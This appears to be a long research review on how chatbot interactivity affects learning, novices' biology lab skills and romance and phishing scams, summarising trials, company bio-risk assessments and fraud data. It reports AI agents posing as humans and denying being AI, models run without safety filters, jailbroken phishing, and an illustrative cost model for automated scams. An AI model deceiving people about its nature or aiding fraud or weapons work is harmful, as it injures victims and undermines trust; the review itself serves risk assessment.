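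Students without AI improved from 30.6% before the session to 56.3% after it, a gain of 25.7 points. With AI access, the gain was 32.9 points, about 1.3 times as large. This ratio is only a rough counterpart to the multiplier, because the two tests used different questions and the students without AI had the web and a library rather than one fixed text. Some students with AI access also broke the rules of the first test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could account for about a fifth of the effect.

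They also pooled 14 other trials that compared students with and without AI. The average gain on unaided tests was 0.19 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.08 to 0.29. One of these trials comes close to isolating what a chatbot adds to a text. Fischer and colleagues had 334 students in Berlin study two excerpts from an economics textbook. Students who could also question an AI tutor about the excerpts scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who had only the textbook.

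AI also makes adaptive tutoring far cheaper. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutoring, expert human tutoring and no tutoring among 2,383 people answering questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Learning gains from AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent. One AI tutor that matched the humans cost about half a cent for each percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor. Even if a chatbot teaches no better than a person, it makes individual tutoring available to people who could not have hired a tutor or would not have dared to tell one what they were trying to do.

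### Performance with help and performance alone

An AI tool can improve a student's work while leaving the student less able to do it alone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions across about fifty classrooms. Some pupils practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of direct solutions.

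During practice, GPT Base raised grades by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had access, and Bastani and colleagues found that they had used the tool as a "crutch". GPT Tutor largely prevented this drop. But Contractor and Reyes calculate that its users scored 0.01 standard deviations below the control group on the exam, so despite their gains in practice, they had learned no more than pupils with a textbook.

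The practice scores are also weak evidence about interactivity. A pupil who copied a solution from GPT Base might have done as well with a printed answer key. GPT Tutor's larger effect may come as much from the teachers' material as from the conversation.

The undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's experiment show a similar split. Among those who used AI, 61% used it mainly to explain ideas or comment on their work, 9% had it do the work and 27% did both. Students who had it do the work submitted essays that graders rated 1.50 standard deviations above the control group's. When the same students wrote without AI a week later, they scored 0.14 standard deviations below the control group. The students who had used AI for explanations kept most of their advantage on the knowledge test.

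These students chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more committed. Randomized experiments avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six in which all learners had the same AI tool, but researchers encouraged some to do more of the work themselves, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. In four of these, the encouraged learners later scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher when working without help.

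Adaptation thus seems to help most when learners do the work themselves, but delaying help is not always better. In the Berlin trial, some students had to read alone for ten minutes before they could use the tutor. Their gain of 0.13 standard deviations was not statistically significant, and it was smaller than the gain of students who had the tutor throughout. Ready access to help can be useful as long as students still attempt the steps themselves. But access alone may achieve little. Adak and colleagues note that long-term access to Khanmigo, an AI tutor from Khan Academy, did not automatically lead students into substantial tutoring conversations.

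Homework has already become a worse measure of learning because students can do better work with assistance than without it. Duchi, Hartog and Sun (2026) argue in *What's Old Is New* that students can now earn higher homework scores without learning more. In their randomised experiment in an introductory probability course, enrolling students in small-group tutorials raised exam grades.

People are also poor judges of how much they have learned. In the small comparison of an essay, a chatbot and a text-based game by Alavi and colleagues, participants rated their own learning and took a five-question quiz 24 hours later. Game players rated their learning lowest, at an average of 3.30 out of 5, compared with 4.07 for essay readers and 4.29 for chatbot users. Yet they answered an average of 2.60 questions correctly, compared with 2.07 for essay readers and 2.93 for chatbot users. With so few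 people in each group, the differences in quiz scores were not statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence against trusting self-ratings than for any particular format. Neither session length nor the number of turns predicted quiz scores.

Contractor and Reyes found a similar mismatch. Access to AI raised students' test scores but not their ratings of their own knowledge. Users' reports of how much a chatbot taught them are therefore weak evidence of what they could do without it.

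### When the task only has to be done once

Schools care about the exam because they want pupils to manage without the tool. Someone who needs to do a task only once, and can keep the chatbot open throughout, doesn't need to manage without it. For example, a fraudster who needs a convincing letter in a foreign language does not have to learn the language. For such a person, the practice score is the better guide, and the 17% loss on the exam is irrelevant.

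The tutoring loop still applies to such a person, but with a different aim. The user attempts a step, reports what went wrong and gets a correction, though the chatbot can give the next step outright instead of small hints. Interactivity adds little when one reply can complete the task, as with the letter, but more when the task has many steps and the user cannot predict which will fail, because fixed instructions cannot cover every mistake.

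A user who follows a chatbot's instructions without understanding the task may fail to notice when the chatbot is wrong. Mistakes are also easy for the chatbot to identify when a pupil types an equation, but harder when an untrained user must describe work done at a lab bench. Tests of knowledge cannot show how much these problems matter in practical work, so researchers have run trials that measure what biology novices can do while they have a model's help.

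## Chatbot assistance and weapons-related skills

Much of the written knowledge behind biological weapons is already in scientific papers and on the web. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a lack of skill, rather than a lack of knowledge, often holds back an untrained person. Part of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and which papers leave out. Novices also struggle to diagnose failure. When an experiment produces nothing, any of a dozen steps could be at fault, and a paper that describes only the successful version gives little clue which.

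A chatbot might fill this gap. The user could describe or photograph what went wrong, try the suggested fix and report back, as in the tutoring loop. If that works, a chatbot could be more dangerous than a library even if it contains no extra information. People planning attacks have asked chatbots about explosives, but without a control group, researchers cannot tell from these cases whether the answers made them more capable.

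### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest laboratory test of this idea between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks in four-hour sessions. The tasks used low-risk materials but together stood in for the work of making a virus.

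The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. All participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but had to work out the method and materials themselves. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

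The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). A difference this small could easily arise by chance (P = 0.759).

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
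| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though cell culture came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the model group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, a significant difference. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner on average.

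Models seem to have helped people get further even when they did not finish a task. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and tracked 22 of them. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21. In an analysis added after the trial, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was about 86%.

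The researchers had designed the trial to detect a much larger effect, planning for success rates of about 19% with the internet and 40% with models. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people in either group completed the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is consistent with a modest benefit and, at the edge of its uncertainty range, with the doubling that the forecasters expected. But a success rate near 27% for novices with mid-2025 models now looks very unlikely, at least within eight weeks.

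### Computer-based tasks and a laboratory pilot

Novices gained far more from models when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, a data company, or SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus several models. Another 47 people, who could program, were each given one of these two conditions for longer coding and design tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours.

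Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, an increase of about 3.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%. The comparison may understate the experts' ability, because they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

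Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Each was given a common three-day bench task. Three of the five people with OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with the internet alone. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

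After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, and laboratory analysis confirmed the intended product in three and two of those cases, respectively. The researchers also offered expert help to anyone who got stuck, so the pilot is weak evidence of what novices could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues present it mainly as a test of whether such studies are feasible.

### From answering questions to working at the bench

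The two larger studies used several of the same models, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than the technology. A test question contains all the information the model needs in precise technical language, whereas a novice at the bench has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details matter and put them into words. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask next or recognise a wrong answer. A model also has no view of the bench unless the user uploads an image, and 40% of the people with models never did.

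Letting a chatbot see the lab bench does not always help the user. In early work on the Los Alamos study, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and sound. It frequently told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but users complained that its long, detailed answers slowed them down.

Laboratory work also slows the exchange between user and chatbot. A pupil who types an equation can learn within seconds whether a hint worked, but participants in the Los Alamos task had to wait overnight to see whether some of their work had succeeded. They therefore had few chances to correct mistakes, however quickly the chatbot replied.

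The Active Site results fit poorly with the common explanation that tacit knowledge accounts for the gap. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because it relies on skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and models appeared to help most with this task. Models gave no such help with assembling DNA, where participants first had to choose the right materials at a computer.

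*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to see what had gone wrong. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the correct materials for this task, but many of them had also requested incorrect ones, and their notebooks showed that they often used those. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, which had made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

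By the new count, only 29 people used suitable materials and a workable method in their final attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), up from 12 out of 56 (21%) in the original count. The 29 may have been unusually capable, so better advice might not have brought everyone else up to 41%. Even so, the models made frequent errors in the transcripts, and a lack of manual skill cannot explain a wrong choice made at a computer.

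### What the trials reveal about interactivity

These trials measure uplift, which combines the effects of conversation and better information, so they cannot give a multiplier for conversation alone. The comparison group in the Active Site trial had unusually little interaction, because its members could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the organisers blocked email and messaging. Outside the trial, a novice might get some of the same back-and-forth from a forum or a friend.

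One task in the study by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to separating conversation from content. For a long virology problem, the researchers gave both groups the published paper describing the central method. Novices without models scored 58% and novices with models 53%, a difference that chance could explain. This was the only one of the eight problem sets on which models did not help. Novices who had a good document may have had little reason to consult a model. However, the researchers had not given the models the paper, the models refused some requests, and the participants' instructions lacked a section by mistake, so the result is only suggestive.

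Models working alone also often outperformed the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. The models answered each question without a conversation, so a novice who copied such an answer would have done better than the typical participant. Many novices tried to check the models' advice, and some apparently rejected correct advice.

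The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues infer that the exchange between person and model is especially valuable on open-ended problems. They may be right, but the result is hard to rely on because a few participants had found some of the exam's questions posted in full online.

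Data on how people used the models offer more support for the idea that conversation helps. Zhang and colleagues had a language model code the participants' written responses. Major corrections of errors were 37 percentage points more common when people had access to models, though the uncertainty range is wide, from 6 to 67 points. Access made no significant difference to how often participants did their own research. Scores also tended to improve as people spent longer with the models, while the scores of people with only the internet barely changed. However, 35% of participants named explanations of concepts as the most useful help, and only 12% named the detection of errors.

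In the laboratory trial, participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 over the average participant's 37 sessions. Heavier use did not predict success at cell culture. This is only weak evidence against the value of conversation, because people who run into trouble may ask more questions. But participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Even without answering questions, a video can show a novice how an experienced person moves their hands.

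The new count by Rodriguez and colleagues also suggests that many people needed a correct answer more than a conversation. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials for assembling DNA, 31 used the wrong materials or method. A reliable written guide could have settled both choices before they began.

The trials lack a group that receives the model's knowledge but cannot talk to the model. Researchers could have the same models write a guide to each task, using the same list of equipment and including advice on common failures. A third group would work with the internet and these guides. The tasks would need to remain low-risk, since anyone could copy a good guide.

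In such a trial on cell culture, 55% of people might succeed with the internet, 62% with the guide and 69% with the chatbot. The guide would add 7 percentage points and the chatbot 14, for a multiplier of 2. If 69% also succeeded with the guide, the multiplier would be 1, and all of the uplift would come from the content. A further group could read a different participant's chatbot transcripts, to test whether troubleshooting helps only when it concerns the reader's own mistakes.

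The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. Reliably telling a success rate of 62% from one of 69% would take about 700 people in each group, roughly nine times the size of Active Site's groups. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to one of the researchers who ran it, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A trial of computer-based tasks would be more practical to start with, because the effects there are larger and participants do not need a laboratory. But it would not show whether a guide works as well as a conversation for laboratory work.

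### Newer models, more skilled users and experts

The models in these trials are now more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes in the transcripts and handled badly written prompts better. The researchers think a new trial could find greater uplift.

Anthropic has run its own trials with newer models, in which people write laboratory protocols but do not carry them out. *Section 2* of an online summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, gives the virology results. Protocols written with its help contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. The average for Opus 4.5 was 5.6, better than for the newer Opus 4.6. This suggests that differences of about one failure may be noise.

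All of these participants could converse with a model, so the comparison shows the value of a better model, not of conversation. A more accurate model would also write a more accurate guide, so uplift could rise a great deal while the multiplier stayed the same. Greater tolerance of bad prompts might benefit only conversation, since people reading a guide do not write prompts.

Better answers also don't guarantee better laboratory work. Before the Active Site trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the METR article. Participants in the trial had access to o3, but most still failed.

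Another objection is that participants used the models badly. They had four hours of general training, and some barely used the models. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Skilled users might well have achieved more.

How much the participants' clumsy prompting matters depends on whom the trial is meant to represent. An ordinary novice would probably prompt clumsily too. A determined attacker could spend months learning to use the models or pay someone who already knew how, so the trial may understate the danger from such a person. In other respects, the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into a working whole, and they used models without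 safety filters.

Safeguards at the time may have done little to stop users. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no indication that safeguards had caused them difficulty. This measure is indirect, because people do not always report refusals, but the figure would probably have been lower if safeguards had regularly stopped participants.

Experts may benefit more than novices. Hong and colleagues note that people with training can ask precise questions and are more likely to spot a wrong answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, adds that experts in neighbouring disciplines may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. But an experienced virologist can already do much of the troubleshooting that a novice needs from a chatbot, so some of the help would be redundant.

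The people who gain most from a chatbot overall could also differ from those who gain most from conversing with it. In the physics experiments by VanLehn's team, dialogue reliably helped more than text only when the text was too hard for the student. By analogy, an expert might gain more than a novice from a model's knowledge but do almost as well with a written answer, while the novice might depend more on being able to ask what the answer means. No trial described here has tested this.

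Experts are harder to study than novices. According to the METR article, expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define in new research than in established procedures. Experts also vary widely in ability. A commenter on the forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that randomisation could deal with this variation if researchers found enough experts, perhaps 100. That would be a large sample for this field. Hong and colleagues report that the few hands-on studies before the Active Site trial, including work by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, had ten or fewer participants or were brief.

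### Company assessments in late 2026

AI companies have had to judge newer models without a laboratory trial on this scale. According to *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, the company now treats several Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The company still had to decide whether Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need for a new weapon, and it concluded that the model could not.

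The reviewers agreed with that conclusion but thought the evidence was thin. They estimated that fewer than ten experts may have carried out the main evaluations behind it, with only three assessing chemical weapons. They also criticised Anthropic for not asking an outside organisation to check its judgement. For Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, Anthropic judged the uplift to people who otherwise could not develop such weapons to be limited, but was less sure how much the model might speed up people with existing expertise.

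These judgements are compatible with the Active Site trial. Mythos 5.1 is a year newer than most of the models in the trial, and a model can help significantly with a weapon without enabling a novice to complete every step. But the judgements rest largely on experts' opinions of a model's advice, and the trial showed how far experts' expectations can differ from what novices do in the lab.

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Unlike the novices in the trials, such scientists may already have the practical skills that a chatbot cannot easily supply.

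Anthropic now restricts access according to the user. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos. Safeguards also hinder legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, but still bars sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

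Developers are also testing the diagnostic ability on which the troubleshooting hypothesis depends. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI designed them to reflect the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work. GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though models still fell short in some areas. The test supplies the data, but a novice would first have to collect it and realise that the model needed it.

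AI agents that plan a task and use software tools could make conversation less important for some of this work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that such tools can make a system more capable than the model alone. If an agent can choose the materials itself, a novice no longer needs to ask the right questions about them. The novice still has to carry out the experiment and report what happened, and follow-up questions could matter most at that stage.

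The METR article proposes running large laboratory trials about twice a year, so that evidence about novices keeps pace with new models. It notes that most costs are fixed and that adding another model is simple once researchers have recruited participants. A model-written guide should be just as simple to add, although a precise multiplier would require pooling several trials.

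## Building trust over days in scams

The novices in the laboratory trials talked to a model for their own purposes, but in a scam the person in the conversation is the target. Two common frauds differ in how much they rely on conversation. A phishing email imitates a trusted sender, such as a bank or an employer, to get the reader to click a link or reveal a password. The same fixed message can go to thousands of people, and it works without a reply. In a romance-baiting scam, often called pig butchering, the fraudster befriends or courts the target for weeks or months before steering them towards a fake investment.

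Romance-baiting is built on conversation. Hardly anyone would pay a stranger whose first message asked for $50,000, so comparing the conversation with that message would give a huge and unstable multiplier. A more useful question is how this kind of fraud changes when scammers can hold conversations cheaply.

### Losses from each kind of fraud

Investment fraud draws fewer complaints than phishing but takes far more money. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that the FBI received 191,561 complaints about phishing or spoofing in 2025 and 72,984 about investment scams. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts losses from investment fraud at $8.6 billion, or about $118,000 per complaint. Phishing is not among IC3's ten costliest categories, the smallest of which totaled $282 million, so the average loss per phishing complaint was less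 than $1,500.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A phishing email can lead to crimes that IC3 lists separately, such as data breaches, and many investment scams involve no courtship. Romance-baiting also spans two categories, investment fraud and "confidence/romance" fraud ($929 million), so its losses cannot be isolated from these figures.

The FBI's 2025 report was the first with a section on AI, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). The section covered 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million in losses. Security Point Break (2026) attributes $632 million of the losses to investment fraud and just over $19 million to romance scams. The totals cover complaints that mention AI, so they miss victims who never realised a model had written to them. They may also include cases in which AI was only the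 bait, such as a fake "AI trading" service.

### How the scams work

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 scam insiders and 5 victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers. Most of these workers were survivors of human trafficking whom criminal groups had forced to run scams in Southeast Asian compounds. The other 30 insiders included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

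The researchers divide the scam into three stages: hook, line and sinker. In the hook, workers contact large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor or wary. In the line, they build trust through daily conversation. In the sinker, senior staff take over and persuade the victim to invest.

The paper finds that 87% of scam labour is systematised conversation that a language model could take over. This figure comes from one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, where 87% worked on the first two stages. The share may differ elsewhere, but insiders consistently described the same split between junior staff who build trust and senior staff who take the money.

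From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this period said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. The researchers heard no reports of AI handling the whole trust-building stage alone. Insiders said the main barrier was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper.

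AI can already greatly increase the number of people one worker contacts. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes a man trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar. Using software built on American AI models, he chatted with more than 100 people at once on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show he targeted some 50,000 people in a month. That is more than 1,600 people a day, so few of them can have had a long conversation with him.

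Recent court cases confirm that fraudsters use AI, but not that they use chatbots to converse with victims. In October 2026, three people admitted to a dating-app fraud that used AI-driven video and took $9 million from victims in 25 US states, Germany and Austria, according to Money Talks News' *Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* (2026).

Some romance scams take relatively small sums from each victim. The same month, US prosecutors charged six people in Madagascar with using fake dating profiles to draw Americans into bogus schemes involving NFTs, a kind of digital collectible. *Prosecutors charge Madagascar scammers in NFT-stealing scheme based on fake online dating* (Starks, 2026) reports about 800 victims and losses of more than $500,000, an average of little more than $600 each.

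### Conversations with real scammers

In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) built Chatterbox, a system in which a language model plays the potential victim, to observe such scams as they happen. They set up accounts for 37 fictional people on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky. Over seven weeks in 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted these accounts, and the system conversed with 568 of the scammers under human supervision.

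Conversations that lasted at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over 7.8 days, and the longest ran to 487 messages over 46 days. In 63% of them, the scammer asked to move to another app, usually early on. Requests for money came much later, and scammers who gave a cryptocurrency address or a payment account typically did so after 70 messages or more.

A language model that classified the transcripts of these conversations found friendliness or shared interests in 96% of them. It found urgency or scarcity in only 7%, although quick scams rely on urgency.

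Scammers revealed a link, an email address, a payment account or another such detail in only 17% of the conversations. They sent about twice as many messages as the fictional victims. Scammers therefore spend much of their labour on conversations that never reach payment. The timings may differ with real victims, because Chatterbox stalled and made excuses to learn about more of the scammers' payment methods.

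### A week of texting with an AI and a human

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could handle the trust-building stage alone. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked each to text two strangers on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each stranger. One stranger was a person and the other, unknown to the volunteers, was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

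The human partners came from the lead researcher's university and had six hours of training. They and the agent followed the same general plan, based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversations platonic. The agent kept summaries of earlier days, delayed its replies and resumed contact after long silences. It denied being an AI if a volunteer asked.

On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who completed the study, about 10 (46%) installed it when the AI asked and about 4 (18%) when the human asked.

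Volunteers also trusted the AI more than the human, giving them average trust scores of 3.78 and 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust and feelings of connection, while the difference in reliability scores could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

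The result for the apps is less certain. With 22 people, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 27% to 65% for the AI and from 7% to 39% for the human. Gressel and colleagues describe the AI's rate as significantly higher, but that depends on how many people agreed to only one of the two requests. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, chance would produce a gap this one-sided about 3% of the time. If one of the four did not, the figure would rise to 7%, above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

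The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked volunteers to try a productivity app that it claimed to have written. People may be more willing to do a friend a favour than to try a game. The researchers used different requests so that volunteers would not become suspicious, but they could have swapped the apps for half of the volunteers to separate the effect of the app from the effect of the partner.

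The AI may also have gained trust by being more attentive rather than more skilful. Volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages, and several praised it as a good listener. Unlike the researchers who ran the contest with elite debaters, Gressel and colleagues did not limit the AI's messages to human length and speed. The human partners in their study were also beginners, and experienced scammers might have done better.

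The study supports the limited conclusion that an early-2025 model could pose as a human friend for a week and gain at least as much trust as a briefly trained person. It cannot show how much money people would have lost. It also cannot show how many times more effective conversation is than a fixed message, because both the model and the person held conversations. Estimating what conversation added would require sending some volunteers the same request in a single message from a stranger.

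### Why phishing results are not comparable

Experiments on AI-written phishing test how well a model writes a static message, often using personal details it has found online. They involve no exchange with the recipient.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, sent emails to 101 people. About 12% clicked the link in an ordinary phishing email, compared with 54% for personalized emails, whether written by human experts or by AI.

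*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on more than 7,700 university employees. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for AI-personalized emails and 24.2% for human-personalized emails, though the researchers sent only 100 human-personalized emails.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization by AI raised the click rate 2.7-fold, but everyone who received a personalized email had public information online, while most recipients of generic emails had none. About 600 people with public information received a generic email, and roughly 6% of them clicked. The click rate for personalized emails was about 1.7 times as high.

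This is still larger than the benefit of having information about the reader in the political experiments, possibly because a phishing email has to seem to come from someone with a reason to write to this particular person.

| Study | Contact | Outcome | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | A week of daily chat | Installed an app | 46% | 18% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Personalized email | Clicked a link | 54% | 54% |
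| Czybik and colleagues | Personalized email | Clicked a link | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The table compares different actions, so it isn't evidence that an email works better than a week of conversation. Clicking a link takes a second and can be an accident, while installing an app takes more effort and some trust. Neither action means the person lost money. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to a payment, so they borrowed rates of 0.6% to 7.9% from legitimate marketing.

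The percentages also describe different groups of people. Phishing studies count everyone who was sent an email, including those who ignored it. Gressel and colleagues counted only people who had agreed to talk every day and did so for a week. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew. If all ten had refused the request, the rates would have been about 31% for the AI and 13% for the human. Outside a study, most strangers would probably never answer the first message. In the advertising test described earlier, fewer than 1% of the people reached had any real exchange with the chatbot.

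Even click rates are hard to compare across studies. Heiding's participants had signed up to receive marketing emails, while the university employees had received phishing training a week before the first emails. The rate also depends on whether researchers count emails or people. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers. Twelve of them clicked, so the rate was 4.5% per email and 11% per person.

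### How the cost of conversation limits the number of victims

Generic phishing was already cheap, because sending a static message to one more person costs almost nothing. AI makes personalized phishing cheap too, at about three cents per email in the study by Czybik and colleagues. Romance-baiting takes up a worker's time in conversation with every new target, so automation could change it far more than it changes phishing.

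The following example uses invented numbers. A fraudster has $10,000 a month to spend on the trust-building stage, and the chatbot is half as successful as a human worker.

| Illustrative example | Human workers | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per conversation | $10 | $0.50 |
| Conversations for $10,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Conversations that end in a theft | 1 in 200 | 1 in 400 |
| Victims | 5 | 50 |
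| Cost per victim | $2,000 | $200 |

The chatbot produces ten times as many victims even though each conversation is less effective. It also makes poorer people worth targeting. With human workers, defrauding someone with $1,000 in savings costs more than the scammer can take, but with the chatbot it is profitable. The scammers whom Gressel and colleagues studied drop people of limited means because building trust takes so much labour.

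The fraudster would soon face other limits, such as finding 20,000 people who reply and keeping enough accounts open to talk to them. Senior staff would still have to collect the victims' money. If each could handle ten victims a month, the human operation would need one senior person and the automated operation five. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this step is too important to entrust to AI, so it may become the bottleneck.

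Spokoyny and colleagues spent an average of $72.61 a month on the language model that wrote Chatterbox's replies to scammers. Chatterbox engaged 568 scammers in seven weeks, so the model cost about 20 cents per scammer. This excludes the cost of phones, accounts and the staff who supervised the conversations.

At that price, it is surprising that scam compounds still rely on people. One explanation is that Chatterbox ran on open models, while the insiders were describing commercial services. Another is that forced labour costs the compounds very little. Yisroel Mirsky, who worked on the seven-day study, told Greenberg that the compounds sometimes also collect ransoms for their workers. Automation could spare people from this abuse, but it would make the fraud harder to find. Erin West, a former prosecutor quoted in the same article, warns that scammers could work from a two-bedroom apartment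 instead of a conspicuous compound.

### Detecting a scam from the whole conversation

A filter can often judge a phishing email in isolation because the email contains the suspicious link or request. When Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet assess 381 emails, it classified 97% correctly and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones as suspicious. Eighteen emails are too few to estimate reliably how often such a filter would block genuine mail.

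The messages that build trust in a romance scam, such as asking whether someone slept well, are harmless in themselves. Gressel and colleagues tested three widely available filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days. The filters checked one message at a time, and the researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if any message triggered an alarm.

Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0% of the dialogues, OpenAI's moderation tool 18.8% and Google's Perspective 1.6%. The researchers inspected the flagged messages and found that every flag was a mistake, such as friendly teasing classified as harassment, so they put the true detection rate at zero. Llama Guard did flag 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which contain open threats. The other two tools flagged none of these because they are designed mainly to detect abusive language.

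The test was demanding. A language model wrote the dialogues, and they ended before anyone asked for money, so the filters had to recognise a fraud before it became visible. A filter that flagged individual messages like these would also flag many real friendships.

Anthropic told Greenberg that it now simulates romance scams before every model launch, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout 97% of the conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably applies to complete scams that include the investment pitch, not to the friendly stage they had studied. In their own 2026 tests, Opus 5 admitted to being an AI when a user called the deception unethical, but never when a user just asked if it was one.

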